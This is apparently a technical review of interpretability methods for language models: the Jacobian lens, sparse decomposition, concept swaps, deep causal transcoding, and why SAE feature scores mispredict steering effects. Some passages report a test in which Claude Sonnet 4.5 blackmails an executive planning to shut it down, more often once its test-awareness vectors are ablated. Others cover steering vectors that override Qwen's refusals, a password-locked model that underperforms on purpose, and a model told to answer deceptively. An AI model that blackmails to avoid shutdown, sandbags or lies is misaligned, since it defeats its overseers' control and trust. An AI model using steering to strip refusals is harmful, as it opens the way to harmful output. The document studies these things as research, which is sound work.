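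Apart from the final normalisation, the dot product $v_w \cdot \delta$ is the average first-order change in the logit of $w$ from adding $\delta$ to the stream. If $\delta$ is a unit-length SAE direction, this is the direction's gain on $w$, averaged over the corpus. The lens vector $v_w$ is also a natural direction for steering, because an edit along it has the largest predicted average effect on the logit of $w$ of any edit of the same length. The lens uses the same vector for reading and writing, unlike an SAE feature.

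To read a stream vector, one computes

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The scale of $J_\ell$ makes almost no difference to this list, but it matters for a gain. The published pseudocode adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. If the average gives every pair of positions equal weight, the sum makes all lens vectors longer by the same factor, 64.5 for prompts of 128 tokens.

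For each prompt, computing the matrices takes one backward pass per entry of the stream, and each pass covers all layers. For a stream with 4,096 entries and 1,000 prompts, that is about four million passes, although one can batch them. Far fewer prompts may be enough. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens computed from ten prompts did better than the two older lenses discussed below, and adding more prompts improved it modestly.

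### Why the average matters

Suppose a direction in the middle layers represents France. A small step along it mostly raises the logit of "Paris" on the prompt "The capital of France is", and the logit of "French" on "Most people in France speak". The Jacobian for a single prompt therefore mixes a general disposition to mention France with the way the model uses the concept in that prompt.

Averaging dilutes effects that are large but occur on only a few prompts. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, a step in activation space raises the logit of "France" by 0.1 on 300 of them and the logit of "Paris" by 1 on ten, with no other effect on either. The average increases are 0.03 for "France" and 0.01 for "Paris". "France" has the higher average even though the largest effect on any one prompt was on "Paris".

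An experiment with injected concepts supports this reading of the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and steered along the lens vector for "lightning" while the model processed the user's message. The model said "lightning" only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. Other concepts gave the same result in most trials, so the vectors seem to make a word available without forcing it into the next token.

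Averaging can also hide effects that vary between prompts. If a direction raises a token on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, its averaged gain is zero.

### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a layer's activations, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. Like the Jacobian lens, the tuned lens has a separate map for each layer, but researchers train each map to reproduce the model's final output distribution. The map can therefore use any information that correlates with the output, even if the later layers do not use it.

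| Lens | Map from layer $\ell$ to the final layer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | Noise in early and some middle layers |
| Tuned lens | Matrix and constant vector, trained to predict the output | Shows the answer and omits intermediate steps |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative | Noise in roughly the first third of the layers |

On a prompt that required the model to work out "Mars" before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth onward. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only word fragments before 58 per cent of the depth.

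Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On multi-step questions, removing the stream's component along the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate word changed the output distribution about twice as much as doing the same with either other lens's vector.

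The lenses ranked in the opposite order at predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Accurate predictions of the output are therefore poor evidence that a lens's directions are useful for editing. In the early layers, the tuned lens's predictions came almost entirely from its constant vector, so they hardly depended on the input.

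### Sparse decomposition by gradient pursuit

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors overlap and one can write the same stream vector as a sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues look for a sum with few terms and no negative coefficients:

$$h \approx \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k .$$

They usually set $k$ to at most 25. In the middle layers, each added lens vector improved the reconstruction more than a random vector would, up to a median of about 25 vectors. They call the set of all such sums the J-space, and the sum closest to $h$ the J-space component of $h$, or lens component for short.

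To find the sum, they use gradient pursuit, a greedy algorithm. With the lens vectors scaled to unit length, a standard version with non-negative coefficients works as follows:

1. Select no vectors at first, so that the residual $r$, the part still unexplained, equals $h$.
2. Compute the dot product of $r$ with every lens vector. Add the vector with the largest positive product to the selection, with coefficient zero, and stop if no product is positive.
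3. Collect the dot products of $r$ with the selected vectors in a list $g$. Changing the coefficients in proportion to $g$ reduces the squared error fastest.
4. Add $a\,g$ to the coefficients, where $a = \lVert g\rVert^2 / \lVert V_S\, g\rVert^2$ and the columns of $V_S$ are the selected vectors. This value of $a$ gives the smallest squared error along that line.
5. Set negative coefficients to zero, recompute $r = h - V_S c$, and return to step 2 until the selection contains $k$ vectors.

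Gradient pursuit differs from a ranking by dot product because it subtracts the contribution of the vectors already selected before choosing the next one. Take three lens vectors, $(1, 0, 0)$ for "big", $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ for "large" and $(0, 0, 1)$ for "Chinese", and the stream vector $h = (2, 0, 1)$. The dot products are 2, 1.6 and 1, so a ranking puts "big" and "large" first. Gradient pursuit selects "big" with coefficient 2, which leaves the residual $(0, 0, 1)$. The dot product of "large" with this residual is zero, because its earlier score came entirely from its overlap with "big". The algorithm therefore selects "Chinese" next, with coefficient 1, and the two selected vectors reproduce $h$ exactly.

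The greedy algorithm can also choose a similar but wrong token when a concept is still forming, and find the right one only a few layers later. In one sum whose intermediate result was 21, the selected vectors included those for 26 and 29.

Even with 25 vectors, the lens component accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the stream's variance at any layer. This would be a poor result for an SAE, but the lens isn't designed to reconstruct the stream.

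The two kinds of dictionary overlap only partly. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied SAE decoder directions by the lens and looked for features whose scores concentrated on a few tokens. About 15 per cent of the SAE dictionary at the best layer met this criterion, not counting features that merely promote the next token. Many of the remaining features track syntax or formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

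### Swapping two coordinates

Steering along a lens vector adds a concept but leaves the old one in place. To exchange a source token $s$ for a target token $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\ \ v_t]$ and compute

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the two coefficients of the linear combination of $v_s$ and $v_t$ that best approximates $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps these coefficients. The component of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors does not change.

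With $v_s = (1, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 0)$, the coefficients are $c = (2, 0)$, since $h$ is exactly twice the source vector. Exchanging them gives $(0, 2)$, so

$$h' = (2, 0) - 2\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (1.2,\ 1.6).$$

Plain dot products would have given 2 and 1.2 instead, because the vectors overlap. Swapping them would move $h$ only to $(1.68,\ 0.64)$, where the source coefficient is still larger than the target coefficient.

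Multiplying out the formula shows that every swap moves the stream along a single line:

$$h' - h = (c_s - c_t)\,(v_t - v_s).$$

The edit is large when the source concept is strongly present and zero when the two coefficients are equal. A swap may therefore fail simply because the coefficients were already close.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Exchanging "spider" for "ant" at all positions changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. Across 50 such questions, the swap made the new concept's answer the top-ranked one in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

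Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers compute the answer from the swapped concept. If the swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contains some of the vector for "6", both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

Other swaps succeeded less often. A test of 192 trials applied the same swap in several kinds of sentence, so replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. The swap succeeded in 76 trials, and in 101 when the edit was twice as large. At the original edit size, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, but none worked for number words. Success depended strongly on how much of the source vector was present before the edit, as expected from the formula. That amount was smallest for number words, perhaps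 because the model represents small numbers along directions other than the lens vectors for their tokens.

### Which part of a concept vector has the effect

These results show that lens vectors can change the output, but other directions for the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the stream just before the model's response to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then used gradient pursuit with 16 lens vectors to split each concept vector into a lens component and a remainder. The lens component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

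For the output, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another that was not among the model's ten most likely answers, and counted how often the new item reached the top five. All edits had the same length.

A second experiment used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. The vector for each intermediate came from other prompts that implied it. The lens component accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. A swap counted as a success if the answer implied by the new intermediate came first.

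| Vectors used for the swap | Naming an item: target in top five | Two-step question: target answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

After an edit to the remainder, later layers might detect the concept and write it back along the lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues blocked this indirect route with the clamp in the last row, which holds the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run.

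The large difference between 59 and 5 per cent compares the effects of the two parts at equal length. In the original vector, the component with 6.5 per cent of the variance has about a quarter of the total length, and the remainder is nearly four times as long as that component. The two percentages therefore don't measure how much each part contributes when the model represents the concept without intervention.

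The naming experiment also tests something close to the lens's definition. Each lens vector is the direction with the largest average effect on a word's logit, and the experiment measures that word's rank. The clamp applies at every layer, including the last few, where lens vectors are nearly the same as unembedding vectors. Clamping a coordinate there nearly fixes the logit itself, so a drop to zero is unsurprising.

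The two-step questions are a harder test because the answer is a different word from the one swapped. The lens component still worked as well as the lens vectors, and clamping the intermediate's coordinates reduced the remainder's effect from 28 to 6 per cent. These results are better evidence that a small part of the stream's variance accounts for most of the effect.

### Outputs that the lens directions barely affect

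The same swap can change one output and leave another unchanged. In three tasks, Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish and had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the first answer to French and the second from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. The continuation stayed in fluent Spanish, although "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about as often in that task as in the other two.

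Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text hardly changed. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in the stream.

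The researchers applied a narrower ablation to a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. They removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model then wrote that the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. It still declined to blackmail the executive in most runs, so its suspicion of being tested explains only part of its behaviour.

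### Limits of the lens

A concept without a single-token name has no lens vector of its own. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate tokens, and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly address this by averaging the activations just before a given word would occur and correcting for the covariance of the residual stream. Swapping these vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, this method sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

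The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the average derivative is a poor approximation so far from the output. Some readings in later layers also make no sense to people. Even a clear list of words doesn't show how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different statements.

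Single tokens may also be slightly the wrong units. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer responded to lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as to random directions. At the start of this range, it responded even more strongly to the SAE features with the most concentrated lens scores. Gurnee and colleagues take this to suggest that lens vectors only approximate the directions the model uses. Their test passed each direction through the MLP layer without the rest of the residual stream, so the ratios may differ when the model runs normally.

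All of these results come from closed models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, announced open-source code and a demonstration on open models, so others can try the same experiments.

### Deep causal transcoding

The Jacobian lens describes an infinitesimal step and names its directions by tokens. Deep causal transcoding starts from steering vectors of a definite length and looks for the ones that matter most, whatever they turn out to mean. For a source layer $s$ and a later target layer $t$, let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change in the activations at layer $t$ when one adds $\theta$ at layer $s$, averaged over token positions and a few prompts. The method approximates this function by a sum of simple units:

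$$\Delta(R\,\theta) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j\, \sigma(v_j \cdot \theta)\, u_j .$$

Here $\theta$ has unit length and $R$ is the steering strength. Each input direction $v_j$ is a candidate steering vector, $u_j$ is the change it produces at the target layer, and $\alpha_j$ is the size of that change. The function $\sigma$ determines how a unit responds to a stronger edit. The last column of the table shows how much the response grows when the input to the unit rises from 1 to 2.

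| Variant | $\sigma(z)$ | Derivatives it matches | Growth from $z=1$ to $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $z$ | First | 2 times |
| Quadratic | $z^2$ | Second | 4 times |
| Exponential | $e^z - 1$ | All orders | 3.7 times |

Training compares the derivatives of the two sides at $\theta = 0$. For the linear variant, this reduces to a singular value decomposition, which splits the averaged Jacobian between the two layers into pairs of input and output directions. The input directions are perpendicular, so their number cannot exceed the stream's dimension. If the model's features overlap, the decomposition mixes them.

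The quadratic variant factorises the second derivatives and can in principle recover overlapping directions. But $z^2$ is the same for $z$ and $-z$, so the variant can't distinguish a direction from its opposite. The slope of $z^2$ is also zero at zero, so a first-order prediction there would miss the unit's effect entirely.

The exponential variant distinguishes the two signs. Its training objective rewards pairs for which steering along $v_j$ at strength $R$ moves the target layer along $u_j$, and penalises pairs that resemble one another. Training requires only ordinary gradients. Training 512 units for ten rounds of updates takes 5,120 backward passes, compared with 4,096 for the model's full Jacobian. The choice of $R$ matters because the first derivative dominates when $R$ is small and noisy higher derivatives dominate when it is large.

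A comparison on the open model Qwen1.5-7B-Chat used steering vectors that make the model comply with harmful requests it normally refuses. Each variant learned 512 directions from between 2 and 16 requests, with the edit at layer 10 and the target at layer 20. The score was the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry", and the direction that scored best on 32 requests was then tested on 100 others. The exponential variant scored highest at every sample size, followed by the quadratic and then the linear variants. This fits the idea that overlap and curvature matter, but the result comes from a single model, and the score is only a proxy for what the model goes on to write.

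Another test used a version of Deepseek-Math-7B trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 3 per cent of problems without the password and 65 per cent with it. The best exponential direction, learned from eight problems and chosen using another 32, raised accuracy without the password to 23 per cent, recovering part of the suppressed ability.

Of the 512 exponential directions in the Qwen experiment, 240 exceeded a chosen threshold for overcoming refusal. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.36, so they were related but far from identical. Their average did not steer better than the best single direction. Ablating the average, however, worked better than ablating any single direction, and most single ablations did not overcome refusal at all. One explanation is that the model normally relies on one main direction for this behaviour, although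 many others can also produce it when added.

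## Why a feature that tracks a concept may not move the output

Researchers usually choose which features to steer or ablate by running the model on prompts with and without some property and picking the features whose activations follow the property most closely. This method measures correlation, which can be a poor guide to how an edit along a feature's direction changes the output.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, by Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen, gives an example. Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical test on activations selected 39 features for questions of this kind. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although the edit vector was only a quarter as long. The gradient predicted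 both changes closely. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What activations alone cannot determine

Let $H$ be the activations at all token positions except the first, written as one long vector, and let $F(H)$ be the output. Suppose someone knows $H$ and $F(H)$ for many prompts but can't look inside the model. Correlations, differences between group averages, rank tests and probe coefficients use only this information.

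If two prompts have activations $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ and outputs 0 and 1, the functions $x_1$, $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$ all fit the data exactly. But steering by one unit along the second coordinate changes the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on which function is the true one. The prompts don't differ in the second coordinate, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the three functions.

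Guo, Li and Chen prove the general version. Let $V$ contain every direction that one can build by adding and scaling differences between observed activations. For any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$, define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1),$$

where $x_1$ is one of the observed activations. The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so $F_\zeta$ fits the data exactly as well as $F$. But its gradient differs from that of $F$ by $\zeta$ everywhere, which changes the predicted effect of an edit with average $\bar\delta$ by $\zeta \cdot \bar\delta$. The actual effect changes by the same amount. If any part of $\bar\delta$ lies outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can therefore give the effect any size and either sign. Assuming that $F$ is smooth doesn't help, because the added term is linear.

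In the held-out data, the part of a steering edit outside $V$ was, at the median, more than 99.9 per cent as long as the whole edit. This is unsurprising, because each group had at most eleven prompts, and eleven points span at most ten dimensions. With enough varied prompts, $V$ might fill the whole space, and the proof would no longer apply. It also does not apply to anyone who has the model's weights, because a backward pass gives the gradient directly. The result is a reason to run that backward pass instead of relying on a correlation.

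### Three reasons a probe mispredicts an edit

A correlation is not yet a prediction in logits. To get one, Guo, Li and Chen fit a linear probe. They compute a feature's score $s$, the dot product of its unit direction with the stream at the last token, and regress the output on it. If the slope is $\beta$ and an edit $\delta(H)$ changes the score by $m$ on average, the probe predicts a change of $p = \beta m$. The first-order prediction is

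$$a = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big].$$

For steering by one unit at the last token, $p$ is the probe's slope and $a$ is the gain. Their difference splits exactly into three terms:

$$p - a = \underbrace{m\,(\beta - v\cdot\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(m\,v - \bar\delta)\cdot\gamma}_{\text{omitted-variable term}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(H)-\bar\delta)\cdot(\nabla F(H)-\gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}} .$$

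Here $\gamma$ is the average gradient and $v = \mathrm{Cov}(H, s)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$ describes how all the activations typically change when the score rises by one.

The Stein residual compares the slope of a line fitted across prompts with the average slope at the prompts themselves. Suppose an activation $x$ is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and $F = x^3$. The fitted line has slope 1, but the derivative of $F$ is 3 at both points. The residual is zero if $F$ is linear or, by a result of the statistician Charles Stein, if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution.

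The omitted-variable term appears when the edit changes something other than what usually changes along with the score. The simplest case has two activations that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, while the output depends only on the second, $F = x_2$. A probe that reads the first activation finds that the output rises by 1 whenever $x_1$ rises by 1, so it predicts that steering $x_1$ by one unit will raise the output by 1. But steering turns $(X, X)$ into $(X+1, X)$, and the output is still $X$. The true effect is 0. In the formula, $v = (1,1)$, $\bar\delta = (1,0)$ and $\gamma = (0,1)$, so the term equals

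$$\big((1,1)-(1,0)\big)\cdot(0,1) = 1,$$

which is the whole gap. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't correct the probe, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ never differ on them.

For ablation, the edit-gradient covariance is the covariance between activation and gain that a dictionary entry has to include. For steering it is zero.

The table gives one example for each term. The column of actual effects follows from evaluating $F$ before and after the edit.

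| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | First-order | Actual | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Edit-gradient covariance |

In the last row, the probe happens to be exactly right, while the first-order prediction is twice the actual effect. The identity explains why the two predictions differ, but we need real interventions to tell which is closer to the actual effect.

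Real dictionaries resemble the case $(X, X)$ more than one might expect, because an SAE can spread one concept over several features that are active together, or absorb it into more specific ones. To measure this overlap roughly, Guo, Li and Chen estimated how well the other active directions predict a selected feature's score. The median variance inflation factors were between 78 and 142 across the four models they studied, which means that the other directions explained 99 per cent of the variance in the score in each model.

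### The size of the gap in four models

The experiments used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one SAE at one layer of the residual stream. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern shown in the prompt, and simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task. Guo, Li and Chen used 7,063 prompts to choose features and a separate 1,755 for all gradients, edits and estimates.

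The probes were fitted only within groups of prompts that shared the same task, answer and length. A probe fitted to all the prompts together mainly picks up differences in answer or length, which accounted for a median of 63 to 82 per cent of the pooled slope.

FDFI, a feature-importance test that accounts for correlations between features, selected 756 feature-task pairs. For these pairs, the gain was a median of only 2.8 to 4.6 per cent of the probe's slope, depending on the model. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each about as large as the slope. The mismatch was worse for the features with the largest slopes, which were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect of steering and had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases.

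Small groups of prompts produce noisy slopes, and noise alone could make a slope much larger than the gain. Guo, Li and Chen therefore simulated the case where the slope and the gain are equal. For the pairs selected by FDFI, the median ratio of gain to slope would have been between 6.7 and 22.6 per cent. None of 20,000 simulations gave a median as low as the one they observed, in any model. But noise does account for many of the differences in sign. Among the FDFI pairs for which both quantities differed clearly from zero, 27 of 141 had opposite signs.

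For single-feature ablations, they compared both predictions with the actual change on each prompt:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with actual effect, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

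The percentages exclude ablations that had no effect. The probe does worse than chance because a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign, and a probe on the last token predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there. Of 548 pairs with a non-negligible first-order effect under ablation, 213 involved a feature that was never active at the last token. The sign comparison therefore exaggerates how misleading a better-designed probe would be.

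Guo, Li and Chen also tried probes that average over all positions. These predicted zero for at most 2 per cent of the pairs, but they still overstated the effect. The first-order prediction was typically between 6 and 30 per cent of the probes' prediction, and the signs differed for 16 to 54 per cent of the pairs. So the choice of position explains much of why the probe did poorly at predicting signs, but it doesn't explain the gap in size.

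The gradient's predictions were also less consistent across models than the sign column indicates. In the two Gemma models, their correlation with the actual effect was only about 0.6, so they predicted the direction of a change better than its size.

### How far the agreement extends

Steering is an easier test of the gradient at small steps than at large ones. When the step was a quarter of the score's standard deviation, the gain was closer to the measured slope than the probe slope was for all 380 features chosen by their probe slopes. But a step of that size typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1 per cent, so the near-perfect agreement mostly confirms that the derivative was computed correctly.

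A step equal to a feature's maximum activation is more informative because it is large enough to matter. In the FDFI selection, it changed the model's top-ranked answer token in 5 to 22 per cent of cases. The gain still had the right sign for about 95 to 98 per cent of the pairs, but the measured slope differed from the gain by more than half the gain's size for 4 to 24 per cent of them.

At five times the maximum activation, the proportion with such a large error rose to between 65 and 74 per cent, as the later layers' non-linear response became important. For features with large probe slopes, it was 39 to 60 per cent. The gain was still closer than the probe to the measured slope for nearly all pairs, but neither was accurate enough at this activation to be a usable forecast.

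All these slopes are central differences, which cancel any response that is the same for positive and negative edits. A one-sided edit could therefore depart from the linear prediction at a smaller edit size than the figures indicate.

Guo, Li and Chen caution that they tested only one layer per model and that Llama-3.1-8B contributed only 23 of the FDFI pairs. They always measured output as the probability of a given answer, so the models never generated text freely. They planned the larger steering steps only after seeing the aggregate results. Repeating the test with a second SAE gave the same large gap in three of the models. For GPT-2, the second SAE reconstructed the stream too poorly to qualify.

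### Choosing features by their effect

Activation-based scores also failed to rank features correctly. With a correct ranking, a large error in predicted size would matter little. Guo, Li and Chen checked, for 28 combinations of a model and a task, whether each score ranked first the feature with the strongest steering response per unit of length. Random choice would pick that feature in about three of the 28.

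| Score | Step of one standard deviation | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDFI statistic | 4 of 28 | 3 | 2 |
| Size of the probe's slope | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Size of the gain | 28 | 16 | 5 |

The gain and the response came from the same prompts, which favours the gain. A second comparison avoided this by choosing sets of up to ten features on some prompts and ablating them on others. Sets chosen by their first-order effect changed the output more than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations. The first-order sets also had a larger effect than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but a different choice of tasks might reverse this advantage. In Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger effect on average. A feature-importance test that accounts for correlations, such as FDFI, may therefore recover some of the information the gradient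 provides.

This comparison ranks a set of features highly if it causes any large change in the log-probability of the answer. Such a set could be a poor choice for someone who wants to remove a concept without harming anything else, and they would need a different criterion.

Work on generated text supports the same conclusion. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, gives each feature two scores based on the tokens that its projection on the unembedding ranks highest. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the change in the model's text after an intervention on the feature. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the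 concept. The evidence is narrow because it comes from single residual-stream features in the Gemma 2 models, but it doesn't depend on a derivative or on the probability of one fixed answer.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. It suggests a partial remedy that still uses a probe: also select features whose directions resemble the probe's direction. These features tended to steer about as well as the top-scoring ones, perhaps because the SAE had split one concept among them. Adding them could recover parts of the concept that the top-scoring features miss.

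### Which features carry the effect of a truth probe

A feature's resemblance to a probe direction is a weak guide to how much ablating it will change the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. A direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They ranked the 16,384 SAE features at that layer by how closely each decoder direction aligned with this truth direction, and again by how strongly each feature influenced the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

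They then ablated different sets and counted how often the answer flipped:

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the truth direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The model answered with a valid "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips don't reflect a general breakdown. The size of the edit doesn't explain them either, since ablating the most aligned features removed 13.9 per cent of the stream's length and ablating the shared ones removed only 5.7 per cent. Ablating the most aligned features also changed the probe's reading about three times as much, so in this task the probe's reading was a poor indicator of whether the answer would change.

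The contrast was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues derived the rankings from half of the statements and tested on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for an equal number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking.

Two further sets of features complicate the case for using gradients. The 16 features with the steepest gradients flipped only 5.4 per cent of answers, no better than the aligned ones. The most effective set flipped 17.6 per cent and was chosen without gradients. It consisted of the features that contributed most to the probe's reading, counting both alignment and activation.

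The likely explanation is that the gradient ranking didn't account for how active each feature was, so it could include features that are nearly always off and have almost no effect when ablated. The ranking also used absolute values, so the selected features' effects could cancel. Guo, Li and Chen multiplied the derivative by the activation and kept the signs, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The truth-probe study didn't use that product to select any of its sets, so we don't know whether it would have beaten the best set there.

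Some of the shared features partly cancelled each other out. Ablating 96 of them flipped 31 per cent of answers, but ablating all 126 flipped only 10 per cent, because the lower-ranked features moved the answer the other way.

The ablation didn't make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The imbalance is smaller in proportional terms, because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times. About 12 per cent of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4 per cent of the "False" answers. The study covers one model, one layer, one SAE and one task.

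### Matches that are never active

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on its activations, a good one with four active entries per input and a deliberately poor one with 13, then matched each true feature to the dictionary entry with the most similar decoder direction. A common standard counts a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90.

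For 17 of the 22 features, the matched entry in the poor SAE was never active when the feature was present alone. The paper's abstract describes this as up to 77 per cent of recovered features, which is an overstatement because only one of the 17 reached the similarity of 0.90 needed to count as recovered.

Bal later repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic program. In the poor SAE, 18 of the 22 features (82 per cent) passed the standard, compared with about 11 per cent in the first run, so its results depend heavily on details of training. Three of those 18 had an entry that was never active. In the good SAE, all 22 features passed, and two had entries that were never active, the same number as in the first run. These two are more interesting because their similarities were above 0.999 and the cause is clear.

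The artificial network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. A single dictionary entry lies along each pair's shared axis, so its direction matches both features if the sign is ignored. But the encoder allows no negative activations, so the entry responds to one feature and is always zero for the other. Better training doesn't help because it only aligns the entry more exactly with that axis.

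These entries do not activate on the second feature, so ablating them has no effect on it. But steering along their directions with a negative sign raised that feature's output 203 and 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. A search by activation would have discarded these two directions, even though they steer almost perfectly.

How often this happens in language models is unknown. Bal also tested a GPT-2 SAE on 83 concepts with a much lower standard of similarity. Seven concepts passed, which is far too few to estimate a rate, and one of them had an entry that was never active.

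### Edits that use a path the model does not

Choosing a direction by its effect guards against features that merely accompany a concept. But it allows the opposite error, in which an edit changes the output through a direction that plays almost no part in the model's normal computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, describes how this can happen with subspace patching. The method takes the activations $x_A$ and $x_B$ on two prompts and copies only the component along a unit direction $v$ from one to the other:

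$$x' = x_B + \big(v\cdot(x_A - x_B)\big)\,v .$$

Even if the output then changes as expected, the model may not store the relevant concept along $v$, because $v$ may combine two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, meaning that its value differs between the prompts but the next weights map it to zero. The other is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output but its value is nearly the same on both prompts.

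Let the output be $y = x_2$, with $x_A = (2, 0)$ and $x_B = (0, 0)$. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is the same in both vectors. Copying either coordinate or the whole vector from A into B leaves the output at 0. But if we patch only along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the component of $x_A - x_B$ along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the patched vector is $(1, 1)$ and the output rises to 1. The two vectors differ only in the disconnected coordinate, and the patch converts half of that difference into a change in the dormant one. Under the paper's assumptions, this equal mixture of the two coordinates gives the largest possible illusory effect.

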